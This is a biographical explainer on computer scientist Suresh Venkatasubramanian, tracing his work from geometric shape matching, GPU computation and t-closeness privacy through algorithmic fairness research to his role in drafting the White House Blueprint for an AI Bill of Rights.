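# Suresh Venkatasubramanian: his career from computational geometry to AI policy

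## Who is Suresh Venkatasubramanian, and what did he work on before fairness?

Suresh Venkatasubramanian is a professor of computer science and data science at Brown University, where he directs the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination, and Redesign (CNTR). He studies algorithmic fairness, meaning whether automated decisions treat people and groups justly. He also co-wrote the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published in October 2022.

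He turned to fairness only around 2013, after almost two decades of work on algorithms, geometry and data. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* records his doctorate, PeerJ's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian* gives the order of his earlier posts, and Data & Society's *Suresh Venkatasubramanian*, from a research institute on whose board he sits, dates his time in government. Put together, the career runs:

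- BTech, Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur
- 1999: PhD, Stanford University, with the thesis *Geometric Shape Matching and Drug Design*, under Rajeev Motwani and Jean-Claude Latombe
- Until about 2007: researcher at AT&T Labs
- About 2007 to 2021: School of Computing, University of Utah
- From July 2021: Brown University
- 2021–2022: assistant director for science and justice at OSTP, overlapping with the start at Brown

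### Shapes and molecules

He arrived at Kanpur interested in artificial intelligence and Turing tests from books he had read, but lost that interest at Stanford. "Within a month, I decided I didn't want to do AI," he recalled in a 2021 profile, Brown CS News' *Suresh Venkatasubramanian Joins Brown CS*. He turned instead to computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem inherently takes, and from there drifted into computational geometry.

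Computational geometry is the study of algorithms for problems about points, shapes and distances. A standard first example is finding the two closest points among a million on a map. Checking every pair takes about 500 billion comparisons. An algorithm that sorts the points and then repeatedly splits the map in half takes a number of steps proportional to n log n for n points, which is tens of millions in this case. Much of the field consists of finding speedups like this or proving that none exist.

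The link to drug design is fairly direct. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Chemists may know several molecules that bind to the same protein without knowing what the pocket looks like. If those molecules all share some three-dimensional arrangement of a few chemically important features, that arrangement (a "pharmacophore") is a good guess at what the pocket requires, and a guide to designing new molecules. Treat each feature as a point and the chemistry becomes a matching problem. Given point sets A and B, find a rotation and shift T such that, for as many points a in A as possible, some point b in B satisfies

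$$\lVert T(a) - b \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Here ε is the allowed error. With perfect data the problem would be manageable, since three matched pairs of points (not in a line) determine the motion, and a program could try triples. Real measurements are noisy, so each triple leaves a range of possible motions. Molecules also bend, so each one can take many shapes.

His publication list in dblp, a computer science bibliography, shows him working on both difficulties. A 1996 paper deals with flexible ligands (the small molecules that bind to proteins). A 1997 paper, whose co-authors included both of his advisers, introduced RAPID, a randomized method for identifying pharmacophores. By 1999 and 2000, the titles no longer mentioned molecules, and he was writing with Motwani and Piotr Indyk on geometric matching under noise, and with Indyk on deciding approximately whether two point sets are the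 same shape.

### The graphics card as a computer

At AT&T Labs, Venkatasubramanian continued to work on geometry, but now with graphics hardware. In *The Graphics Card as a Stream Computer*, a short note from October 2003, he argued that a computer's graphics chip could serve as a general processor for stream computation, in which each item of data is handled as it arrives.

An ordinary processor, or CPU, must keep fetching instructions and data from memory, which is slow. To hide the delay, chip designers had been using more and more of the chip's area for caches, which left less for arithmetic. Graphics chips had avoided this bottleneck because drawing is so regular. A program sends the card a list of points, lines and facets. The card runs one small program on every point, breaks the resulting scene into pixel-sized fragments, and runs a second small program on every fragment. Conceptually,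 each pixel on the screen is its own processor, and all of them work at once.

That regularity comes with strict limits. Every item in the stream gets the same function. The small programs could branch but, with minor exceptions, could not loop or jump, and each processing unit had only a few fast registers for storing data, even though the best cards of the day carried 256 megabytes of memory. The note's central argument is that these restrictions make the hardware fast. Because every item gets the same treatment, the instructions can stay on the chip, which avoids a slow fetch for each one. Without loops, the pipeline doesn't stall. And because the programs barely use memory, small caches are enough, which frees transistors for arithmetic.

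In 2003 this was an unusual way to view a graphics card, which most people bought for games. Nvidia's CUDA, the toolkit that made general programming on its cards routine, was still about four years away. To compute anything on a card, a programmer had to express the problem as a picture and read the answer from the pixels. For example, a Voronoi diagram divides a map according to which of several sites is nearest. A programmer can produce one without calculating the boundaries by drawing a cone of a different color over each site and viewing the cones from above. The card automatically keeps only the surface nearest the viewer at each pixel, so the color shown there identifies the nearest site.

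His note cites theoretical work on graphics hardware from the late 1980s and a growing list of applications, from intersecting solid objects to solving differential equations. He was also interested in the hardware's limits. He, Sudipto Guha and two colleagues had shown that finding the median of n numbers takes n passes through the standard graphics pipeline, compared with a number of passes proportional to log n in the usual streaming model. With one extra hardware operation, a test of whether a value lies between two bounds, a randomized method brings the number back down to log n. He ends the note by asking what this kind of restricted streaming can compute in general.

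### t-closeness

His best-known work before he turned to fairness was on privacy. Hospitals and statistical agencies publish tables with one row per person. Deleting the names does not make such a table anonymous, because zip code, birth date and gender can together identify someone, and anyone may be able to find those in a voter list. Researchers call such columns quasi-identifiers, and they call the column worth protecting, such as a disease or a salary, the sensitive attribute.

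The first fix was k-anonymity, which Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced around 1998. The publisher makes the quasi-identifiers less precise (age 27 becomes "20s", zip code 47678 becomes "476**") until every row is identical, on those columns, to at least k − 1 others. An outsider who knows Bob's age and address can then narrow him down only to a group of at least k rows. But if every row in that group lists heart disease, the outsider learns that Bob has heart disease without knowing which row is his.

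In 2006 Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues responded with ℓ-diversity, which requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, this means ℓ different values; stricter versions also prevent a single value from dominating the group. In *t-Closeness* (2007), Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian showed two ways in which ℓ-diversity also leaks information.

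One problem is skew. Suppose 10,000 people are tested for a virus and 1% are positive. A group in the published table that is half positive and half negative is as diverse as a group can be with two possible values, yet an outsider who places Bob in it now puts his chance of infection at 50% instead of 1%. A group with 49 positives and one negative also gets the same diversity score as a group with one positive and 49 negatives, though anyone would care which of the two they were in.

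Information can also leak when the sensitive values in a group are similar. If the diseases in Bob's group are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer, the group has three distinct values, but an outsider can still tell that Bob has a stomach disease. Li and colleagues found the same problem in an experiment on 30,162 US census records, with occupation as the sensitive column. They sorted occupations into three broad families and looked for groups whose members all fell into one family. Of the 21 minimally blurred tables that met an entropy-based version of 2-diversity, 13 contained such groups. In one table, an outsider could infer the occupational family of 916 people.

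Their alternative, t-closeness, limits how much an observer can learn about Bob from his group in the table. The observer starts with some belief about Bob. If the publisher first released only the sensitive column, with nothing to connect values to people, the observer would learn the overall distribution, Q, and update that belief. If the full table then came out, the observer would find Bob's group, learn the distribution P within it, and update again. The method allows the first update because learning about the population is the reason for publishing data at all. It limits the second, which is about Bob, by requiring the distance between P and Q to be no more than a threshold t in every group.

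The definition of "distance" is then crucial, and here Venkatasubramanian's training in geometry shows. The paper uses a table of nine salaries, from 3K to 11K in steps of 1K. One group in the published version contains {3K, 4K, 5K} and another {6K, 8K, 11K}. Intuitively, the first group reveals more, since everyone in it is badly paid. A textbook measure such as variational distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) misses this difference. It is 2/3 for both groups, because it treats 3K and 11K as no further apart than 3K and 4K.

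Earth mover's distance can see it. Picture P as piles of earth along the salary scale and Q as the holes to fill. The distance is the least total work, amount of earth times distance carried, that fills the holes. When the m possible values lie in order and the full length of the scale counts as 1, there is a simple formula:

$$D[P,Q] = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\left|\sum_{j=1}^{i}(p_j - q_j)\right|$$

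The inner sum is a running total of surplus earth, which measures how much has to move from each salary to the next. In the whole table, each salary has probability 1/9. In the group {3K, 4K, 5K}, three salaries have probability 1/3 and the rest have none. From the lowest salary up, the running totals in ninths are 2, 4, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. They add up to 27 ninths, or 3, and dividing by m − 1 = 8 gives a distance of 0.375. For {6K, 8K, 11K}, the totals, ignoring signs, are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. They add up to 12 ninths, which gives a distance of about 0.167. A publisher who sets t at 0.2 would have to break up the low-paid group. The paper shows one way to do this, by grouping 3K with 5K and 9K and rearranging the other rows, which brings every group's salary distance down to about 0.167 or less.

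The rule has limits, most of which Li and colleagues state. It doesn't stop someone from picking out Bob's row, so a publisher may want k-anonymity as well. It also makes the data less useful, because it weakens links such as the one between age and disease, which can reveal private information but are also what medical researchers want to study. And the number t is hard to interpret. Raising the probability of an illness from 1% to 11% moves the distribution by 0.1, as does raising it from 40% to 50%, though the first is an elevenfold increase and the second an increase of a quarter.

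A deeper difficulty affects the whole family of rules: the publisher must guess in advance which columns an outsider might already know. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, avoids the guess and has largely displaced these rules in research. It constrains the procedure that produces an answer and not the look of the published table. A randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible outputs,

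$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

In words, differential privacy means that any given output is almost as likely whether or not Bob's record is in the data, whatever else the observer knows. Some short biographies list differential privacy among Venkatasubramanian's fields, but t-closeness is not an instance of it, because a table can satisfy t-closeness without any randomness.

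In 2017 the International Conference on Data Engineering gave him its award for influential older papers. Brown University and Data & Society both say the award was for his work on privacy, but neither names the paper. It was almost certainly this paper, which appeared at the conference in 2007 and is his only privacy paper there listed by dblp.

### Utah and the geometry of probability

By then he had been at the University of Utah for about a decade. He started there as the John and Marva Warnock Assistant Professor. In 2010, according to a biography from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, he won a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for promising junior faculty, for work in "the geometry of probability".

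A probability distribution over m outcomes is a list of m numbers, so one can treat it as a point in m-dimensional space and ask geometric questions, such as which of a million distributions is nearest to a given one. But the natural measures of difference between distributions are often not distances in the ordinary sense. The most common, Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not symmetric. It is about 0.51 from a fair coin to one that lands heads 90% of the time, and about 0.37 in the other direction. It also breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Fast search methods rely on that rule to discard whole regions of candidates without checking each one.

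Venkatasubramanian, Amirali Abdullah and John Moeller worked on this problem for Bregman divergences, a family that includes Kullback–Leibler. The title of their paper, which dblp dates to 2012, refers to approximate near neighbors in sublinear time, "beyond the triangle inequality". Sublinear here means that answering a query takes less time than reading through the data once.

Another line of work used kernels. A kernel K(x, y) is a function that scores how similar two points are, typically near 1 when they are close and near 0 when they are far apart. From it one can build a distance between whole collections of points:

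$$D_K^2(P,Q) = \sum_{p,p' \in P} K(p,p') + \sum_{q,q' \in Q} K(q,q') - 2\sum_{p \in P,\, q \in Q} K(p,q)$$

The first two terms measure how similar each collection is to itself, and the last subtracts how similar they are to each other. The formula doesn't require pairing points in P with points in Q, which was the computationally intensive part of matching molecules. It works equally well for a sample from a probability distribution and for the outline of a shape, and a 2011 paper with Sarang Joshi, Raj Varma Kommaraju and Jeff Phillips covers both. In hindsight, much of his work before 2013 seems to address the single question of how far apart two things are, first for molecules, then for salaries, then for distributions in general. However, on his University of Utah page, he called his interests a random walk.

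### The Geomblog

During most of this period he also wrote a blog, The Geomblog, subtitled "ruminations on computational geometry, algorithms, theoretical computer science and life". Its surviving posts date back to at least May 2004. In October 2015 he remarked that blogging forced him to write clearly. Before he began covering fairness, he wrote mostly about academic life, including conferences, teaching and students' thesis defenses, with the occasional film review or parody of a recruiter's email.

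Venkatasubramanian's *Who owns a review, and who's having the conversation ?* (February 2016) is a fair example of how he wrote. He had suggested publishing the anonymous reviews his papers received, and was surprised when potential reviewers objected strongly, some saying they might refuse to review his work. He explained the disagreement by saying that authors see a review as a conversation with the reviewer, meant to improve the paper, while reviewers see it as advice to the editor, who then passes some of it on. In the reviewers' view, the author is reading advice addressed to someone else, which would also explain why reviews so often seem curt. He rejected the objections based on copyright and ethics, but gave up the plan anyway, mainly because publishing criticism of his papers might hurt his more junior or disadvantaged co-authors in a way it wouldn't hurt him.

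A series of posts on the blog about clustering, the task of sorting data into groups of similar items, also grew into a book project with Sergei Vassilvitskii. Venkatasubramanian's *Time to cluster !* (February 2016) announced a contract with Cambridge University Press.

In a surviving partial draft of *Clustering*, Vassilvitskii and Venkatasubramanian complain that people usually present the subject as a bag of tricks, and set out to explain the intuitions behind the methods. Their first algorithm chooses k centers so that no data point is far from its nearest center. It starts with any point, then repeatedly adds the point farthest from its nearest center until there are k centers. If r is the largest remaining distance between any point and its nearest center, then the k centers and that farthest point make k + 1 points that are all at least r apart. Any way of forming k clusters must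 put two of these points together, and a cluster that contains both has a radius of at least r/2. The algorithm's result is therefore never worse than twice the best possible. Guaranteeing anything better than a factor of two is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient algorithm for it is likely to exist.

The draft then explains a limitation of its own result. A single stray point can pull a center far from where it belongs, so a provably good answer may still be meaningless. The draft adds that the choice of distance measure matters, because different measures will sort the same data into different groups. The book does not seem to have been published, as dblp listed no such title as of April 2025.

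## Why did he move from geometry to algorithmic fairness, and what did he contribute?

Venkatasubramanian told Brown CS News that the change began in 2013, when he was about to go on sabbatical and people were encouraging him to take a new view of his field. He first thought of studying what the geometry of music reveals about its aesthetics. But he had just found "Human Readable", a short story by the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow, which led him to wonder what it would mean to have algorithms embedded everywhere, and how people would know whether one was controlling their lives. He described this as a lucky guess that proved right.

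He gave this account in 2021, when fairness was in the news almost daily, so hindsight may have shaped it. Nearer the time, in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, the paper that established him in the field, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) thank Mark Gould for telling them about a court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, which "helped to set us down this path in the first place". The two accounts are compatible, since the story may have given him the question and the case may have given him a version of it precise enough to study mathematically.

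### Disparate impact

Duke Power required a high school diploma and intelligence test scores for certain jobs. These requirements had little to do with job performance, and they kept a disproportionate number of Black employees out of those jobs. In 1971 the US Supreme Court ruled against the company even though its rules never mentioned race. The decision created the doctrine of disparate impact, which covers practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group.

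The usual first check is the four-fifths rule, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) traces to federal regulations called the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under it, a practice has a disparate impact if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. An employer who hires 30% of minority applicants and 50% of majority applicants has a ratio of 0.6 and fails. Failing isn't illegal in itself, because the employer can still argue that the practice is a business necessity.

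Feldman and colleagues wanted to check for disparate impact without seeing the algorithm, which a company may want to keep secret, so they proposed looking at the data instead. Suppose hiring software receives applicants' zip codes, schools and test scores, but not their race. If someone can work out race from that information, the software can in effect use race. Otherwise, it cannot treat the groups very differently, however it works inside.

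Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure of how well someone can work out race. If 90% of applicants are white, a program that always answers "white" is right 90% of the time and has learned nothing. The paper therefore uses the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates within the two groups:

$$\mathrm{BER} = \frac{\Pr[f(Y)=0 \mid X=1] + \Pr[f(Y)=1 \mid X=0]}{2}$$

Here X is the group (0 for the minority, 1 for the majority), Y is all the other data, and f is a rule for guessing X from Y. Flipping a coin and always answering "white" both score 0.5.

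A hiring decision is itself a crude way to guess someone's group: assume that everyone the employer hired belongs to the majority and everyone else to the minority. In the example, this guess is wrong for the 50% of majority applicants who missed out and the 30% of minority applicants who got in, for a balanced error of 0.40. Had the employer hired 37.5% of the majority, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the balanced error 0.4625. In general the borderline is

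$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\beta}{8},$$

where β is the share of the minority group that the employer selects. A decision that fails the four-fifths rule always gives away group membership with an error no higher than this. So an auditor can run the argument backwards, by training the best possible predictor of group membership. If even that predictor's error stays above the borderline, no decision based on the same data can fail the rule, provided it selects at least a share β of the minority.

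That proviso matters when selection is rare. An employer who hires 2% of minority applicants and 3% of majority applicants has a ratio of 0.67, which clearly fails. But the balanced error is 0.495 and the borderline is 0.4975, and both are hard to distinguish from chance in a real data set. Feldman and colleagues noticed that a company could exploit this by interviewing many minority applicants and not hiring them. The test also depends on a good predictor, because an auditor who uses a weak one may certify data that would fail with a better one.

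If the data fail, the second half of the paper gives a way to repair them. Take a numerical column such as a test score, and rank people within their own group. Then replace each person's score with the median of the scores that people at the same rank have across the groups:

$$\bar{y} = F_A^{-1}(F_x(y))$$

F_x(y) is the rank of score y within group x, and F_A⁻¹ turns that rank back into a score on a common scale. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on the SAT with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both end up with 625, the median of the two scores, which with two groups is their midpoint. The adjusted scores contain no information about gender, but the order within each group stays the same. A user who wants to keep more of the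 original information can move the scores only part of the way.

The common scale is the one with the smallest total earth mover's distance from the groups. Venkatasubramanian had used the same measure for salaries in t-closeness. Salvatore Ruggieri also linked t-closeness to fairness, in a 2014 paper on using it to control discrimination.

How much the repair lowers accuracy depends heavily on the data. Feldman and colleagues tested it on three data sets, all of which failed the four-fifths rule before the repair. On census records for 48,842 people, used to predict who earned more than $50,000, a full repair for gender lowered balanced accuracy from about 74% to 72%. On 1,000 German credit records, a full repair for age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than chance. The researchers point out that lower accuracy can be desirable if the model had been accurately reproducing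 past discrimination. That is a fair point, but it doesn't give a lender a way to tell whether the lost accuracy came from reproducing discrimination.

The repair also raises a legal problem, because it requires knowing everyone's group and changes identical scores by different amounts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a city had intentionally discriminated against candidates who did well on a firefighter promotion exam when it discarded the results because of their disparate impact. The paper's third data set is the 118 exam results from that case. The authors acknowledge the "circularity" and leave it unresolved.

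The same repair is also useful for auditing. Deleting race from a loan model's inputs doesn't remove its influence if zip code can stand in for it. In *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016) therefore used the repair to remove information about a feature from the other columns, then measured how much a model's accuracy fell. An auditor can do this without seeing inside the model or retraining it. But the method treats one column at a time, so it may miss information that only a combination of columns reveals.

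### Two worldviews

Venkatasubramanian also wrote about these questions on The Geomblog, including in an October 2015 post titled "An algorithm isn't 'just code'". In September 2016 he wrote there that he and his colleagues had spent two years trying to "mathematize" discussions of fairness and bias. He had found this harder than any of his other attempts to connect computer science with another subject, because the words kept changing meaning with the context. He added that he had no idea whether the result was any good.

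*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) provides a framework for comparing definitions of fairness by what someone would have to believe about the world for each one to be right.

They describe a decision as a passage through three spaces, each with its own notion of distance. The construct space holds the qualities that the decision maker really cares about. For a college, one of these might be grit. The observed space holds what the college can measure, such as a score on a grit questionnaire. The decision space holds the outcomes. A procedure f is fair if people who are close together in the construct space get similar outcomes:

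$$d_P(x,y) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d_O(f(x),f(y)) \le \varepsilon'$$

Nobody can see the construct space, so anyone who wants to guarantee fairness has to assume something about it. One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that measuring people barely distorts the distances between them. Another, "we're all equal", is that groups have nearly the same distribution of the relevant qualities, so a large gap between them in the measurements must come from the measuring. A weaker reading of "we're all equal" uses the same mathematics but accepts that groups may really differ for reasons outside their members' control, such as worse schools, and holds that the decision maker ought to disregard those differences.

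Suppose one group averages 100 points lower on the SAT. If what you see is what you get, the college should treat equal scores equally, because adjusting for group would give equally able applicants different outcomes. If we're all equal, the gap is an artifact of biased measurement, and treating equal scores equally carries that bias into admissions. The college should then compare applicants with others in their own group, much as the 2014 repair does. More data of the same kind won't settle which assumption is right, because the scores don't show whether the gap reflects a difference in ability.

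Friedler and colleagues place their own earlier method, along with the four-fifths rule, under the assumption "we're all equal". The earlier paper had taken its measure from the law without stating that assumption. They also prove a smaller impossibility result, that even with perfect measurements a yes-or-no decision can't be entirely fair in their sense, because two nearly identical applicants will fall on opposite sides of the cutoff.

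The paper ties individual fairness (treating similar people similarly) to the first worldview and group fairness to the second. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) disputes that pairing. A decision maker could first adjust people's features for the disadvantages of their group, then treat people with similar adjusted features similarly. This would be individual fairness suited to the "we're all equal" worldview. On this view, individual and group fairness measures need not conflict, even though the worldviews do.

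In an October 2016 post called "Modeling thorny problems", Venkatasubramanian wrote that computer scientists are used to ranking solutions, for example by speed or quality of approximation. He compared work on fairness to a partial order, in which some pairs of items have no ranking. In his view, researchers can make progress within one formulation of the problem, but when they compare the best versions of two formulations, they are arguing about beliefs. He concluded that the choice of question matters more for progress than any particular solution. That December he taught a short course on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning in Allahabad, India.

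### The abstraction traps

The repair and the three-space framework both treat the data as given. In policing, though, past decisions affect the data, because software sends officers to a neighborhood, they record the crime they find there, and those records go back into the software. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) proved this can run away in a simple model with two neighborhoods. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in one and 11% in the other, the software ends up sending every patrol to the second. Discarding more of the records from heavily patrolled areas prevents this in the model, but the proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

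Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the criticism to the whole field. Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, co-authors of the papers on disparate impact, auditing, worldviews and policing, wrote it with the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, the technology researcher danah boyd and the sociologist Janet Vertesi. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else. The authors argue that fairness belongs to courts and workplaces as a whole, so a researcher who studies only the box will miss it. They describe five traps:

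- Framing trap: leaving people out of the model. A bail tool may come with a guarantee of equal treatment, but the guarantee can fail if judges follow only some of its recommendations.
- Portability trap: reusing a tool in a setting it doesn't fit. Assumptions that suit a hiring system may be wrong for bail, and even two courts may have different concerns.
- Formalism trap: mistaking a formula for the concept. After the four-fifths rule, a court still asks whether the practice is necessary and whether the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative.
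- Ripple effect trap: overlooking how a tool changes the people around it. Judges who see scores for dangerousness may come to give less weight to rehabilitation.
- Solutionism trap: assuming that the answer is technology. Instead of building a better bail tool, a state could presume that people facing nonviolent charges should go free.

They advise designers to go through the list in reverse, starting with whether to build anything.

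Venkatasubramanian and Friedler were partly criticizing their own earlier work. The paper cites their disparate impact work as an example of the framing, portability and formalism traps, and calls it incorrect to think of disparate impact "as the 80% threshold alone". This criticism is a little harsh, since the earlier paper mentioned the business necessity defense, although its algorithm used only the threshold.

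The advice is more convincing as a list of questions than as a method. Selbst and colleagues admit that no one can model every social influence on a system, and suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution or a human decision, in the model. They don't say how to tell whether a designer has included enough.

### Objections to formal fairness

One objection is that fairness constraints can hurt the people they are meant to help. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues illustrate this in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) with the example of diabetes screening, using survey and laboratory data on about 18,000 US patients. Because screening takes time and money, they assume it is worthwhile only for patients whose risk is above 1.5%. By that standard, doctors should screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients.

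If doctors must screen the same share of each group, say the riskiest 85%, the risk cutoff falls to about 1% for White patients and rises to about 2.5% for Asian patients. Some low-risk White patients then get a test whose burdens outweigh its benefits, and some Asian patients who need the test don't get it. Hiding race from the model also does harm, because the model then underestimates the risk for Asian patients, and nearly 14% of them miss a screening that would have been expected to benefit them.

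This example counts against the disparate impact work mainly where that work seeks exact equality, which is roughly what a full repair produces. The original, unequal policy would pass the four-fifths rule, because its ratio is 76 to 93, or about 0.82. "What you see is what you get" is also a reasonable assumption here, because laboratory tests can show who has diabetes, and the 2016 framework already implies that group constraints are unfair in such cases. In hiring or policing, however, the recorded outcome may be someone's past judgment, and the welfare calculation is only as reliable as that record.

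In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, makes a different objection. He argues that comparing groups is too narrow a way to look for injustice. His example is COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica journalists found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as White ones. Narayanan asks whether using it would be just if that gap disappeared. Courts would still be detaining people for crimes they might commit, possibly based on a score they couldn't understand or challenge.

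Narayanan's example from hiring is harder to answer. When testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background of an applicant's video, one assessment tool gave a much higher score. Such a tool could pass a bias audit as long as bookshelves helped every group equally. Narayanan calls fairness work in such cases a bandage for a bandage, because the tool already distracts from a hiring process that doesn't work. But he credits the fairness movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a résumé screener with a gender bias.

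Selbst and colleagues had conceded much of this six years earlier. They called it a "category error" to treat fairness as something that technology can have apart from its social setting, and Narayanan cites their framing trap. They had also said that definitions of fairness are politically contested, that defendants need ways to dispute a score, and that some tools shouldn't exist. But they were trying to reform the field, and still hoped that better-informed researchers could build fairer systems. Narayanan, who has moved on to other subjects, doubts that fairness should be the central question. Selbst and colleagues also didn't anticipate the welfare objection. They warned that a formula may fail to capture fairness, but didn't show that satisfying the formula can make every group worse off.

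### Conferences, courts and civil liberties

Venkatasubramanian was also a founding member of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), according to Data & Society (2022). The conference, which brings computer scientists together with lawyers and social scientists, was first held in 2018 under the name FAT*. The paper on the five traps appeared at its second meeting, in Atlanta. He also served on the council of the Computing Community Consortium, which helps set research directions for computing in the United States.

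Outside academia, he sat on the board of the American Civil Liberties Union in Utah from 2017 to 2021, according to Brown University. He advised New York City on its Failure to Appear Tool, which estimates the risk that defendants will miss court dates. The 2019 paper uses the same kind of prediction as its main example. He was also on a research advisory council for the First Judicial District of Pennsylvania, which runs Philadelphia's courts, and on a Utah State Auditor's commission on protecting privacy and preventing discrimination.

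## What did he do at the White House science office?

Venkatasubramanian announced on May 17, 2021, in a Geomblog post called "Transitions", that he was joining OSTP to work with Alondra Nelson on fairness and bias in technology. Nelson, a sociologist, held the new post of deputy director for science and society. His title was assistant director for science and justice. According to the Brown Daily Herald's *Brown professor Suresh Venkatasubramanian tackles societal impact of computer science*, his appointment ended on August 15, 2022, seven weeks before the Blueprint appeared.

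Congress set up OSTP in 1976 to advise the president on science and technology and to coordinate policy between agencies. It can't make laws or regulations. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix (2022), in *Unpacking the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, that its staff couldn't even talk to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission without lawyers in the room. An adviser there gets things done mainly by persuading people elsewhere in government.

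According to the Herald, he coordinated federal work on technology and tried to keep agencies' policies consistent. Besides the Blueprint, his portfolio included misinformation, which he told Hendrix was a much harder problem.

### How OSTP wrote the Blueprint

In October 2021, Nelson and Eric Lander, then OSTP's director, proposed a bill of rights for "an AI-powered world" in a *Wired* op-ed. Venkatasubramanian credits the op-ed with the vision for the bill. Many organizations had already published lists of AI principles, so the plan was to attach practical steps to each principle.

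OSTP spent the next year gathering opinions. An appendix to the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) lists six public panels, two listening sessions with about 300 participants, and 130 written responses to a request for information on biometric technologies such as face recognition. The respondents included Clearview AI, Palantir, the International Association of Chiefs of Police, the Innocence Project and several public defenders. Staff also met privately with companies and advocates, including a group of high school activists whom Venkatasubramanian remembered with particular enthusiasm.

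He opened two of the panels. At the criminal justice panel, speakers questioned whether predictive policing and pretrial risk scores were valid, and warned that people tend to defer to a score even when it is wrong. At the social welfare panel, speakers said that fraud detection and digital identity checks can shift work from agencies to claimants. Some wanted governments to use automated decisions only to grant benefits, not to take them away. The final text has a milder version of this idea, in which software in sensitive areas may deliver good outcomes directly, but a person should consider any high-risk decision first.

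Agreement within the government took longer. Agencies commented throughout, and OSTP tested draft ideas on them to see whether the advice made sense for, say, a labor regulator. Venkatasubramanian told Hendrix that part of the delay came from making sure everyone in the government was comfortable with the wording. That may also explain why the phrase "where appropriate" appears so often.

The Blueprint names no individual authors. Nelson led the effort and was also OSTP's acting director for several months after Lander left in February 2022, according to *Nelson to Depart OSTP Post* by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. The launch announcement, *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* by Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer (2022), doesn't carry Venkatasubramanian's name because he had already left. Sorelle Friedler, his co-author on the disparate impact paper and much other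 work, was by then OSTP's assistant director for data and democracy. Data & Society calls Venkatasubramanian a co-author of the Blueprint, while his Brown University profile says he "helped co-author" it. He told Hendrix that "a whole team of us" had worked on it. So he was one of the writers, but it isn't possible to tell which passages he wrote or to separate his influence from Friedler's.

### Why it doesn't define AI

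The Blueprint applies to any automated system that could "meaningfully impact" people's rights, opportunities or access to critical resources and services. Despite its title, it doesn't define artificial intelligence. Rights include free speech, voting and privacy; opportunities include education, housing, credit and jobs; and critical services include health care and government benefits. "Automated system" covers almost any computation that helps to make a decision about people, so whether the Blueprint applies depends almost entirely on the system's potential impact.

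Venkatasubramanian had a practical reason for this. "What someone might call linear regression, someone else might call machine learning," he told the Herald, and a third person might call it AI. Linear regression is an old statistical method that fits a straight line to data. If a rule covers only AI, a company can advertise its product as AI to customers and describe it as ordinary statistics to a regulator. He told Hendrix that agencies did something similar when the White House asked about their own use of AI. In Brown University's *Brown computer scientist aims to protect people* (2022), he also gave the example of a spreadsheet whose score keeps someone in jail before trial, which he considered as bad as a sophisticated AI system that does the same.

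He also predicted that the European Union, then drafting its AI Act, would struggle to define AI. He was partly right. The EU agreed on a definition and passed the law in 2024, but in February 2025 the European Commission had to publish guidelines explaining what the definition covered, including how to treat methods as simple as linear regression.

The American approach has its own drawback, because people can argue about "meaningfully" just as they argue about "AI". The appendix lists bail algorithms and hiring software, but also smart home systems and traffic control. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who joined the Hendrix interview, thought agencies could settle such questions sector by sector, since a housing regulator knows which housing decisions matter. That works only where a regulator has the authority. Engler gave the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,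 which can act against employers that use a hiring tool but not against the company that sells it.

### The five principles

Venkatasubramanian's summary for Hendrix was that technology should work, shouldn't discriminate, shouldn't collect data "willy-nilly", should be visible and accountable, and should have human backup. Most of the Blueprint's 73 pages explain how to achieve this. One expectation from each part shows how specific they can be:

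- Safe and effective systems: developers should compare a new system with the procedure it would replace, including human decisions, and be prepared not to deploy it.
- Algorithmic discrimination protections: they should evaluate several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact.
- Data privacy: when someone withdraws consent, the organization should, where the law allows, remove that person's data even from machine learning models built with it.
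- Notice and explanation: where the stakes are high, as in criminal justice, organizations should use only models whose full behavior they can explain in advance.
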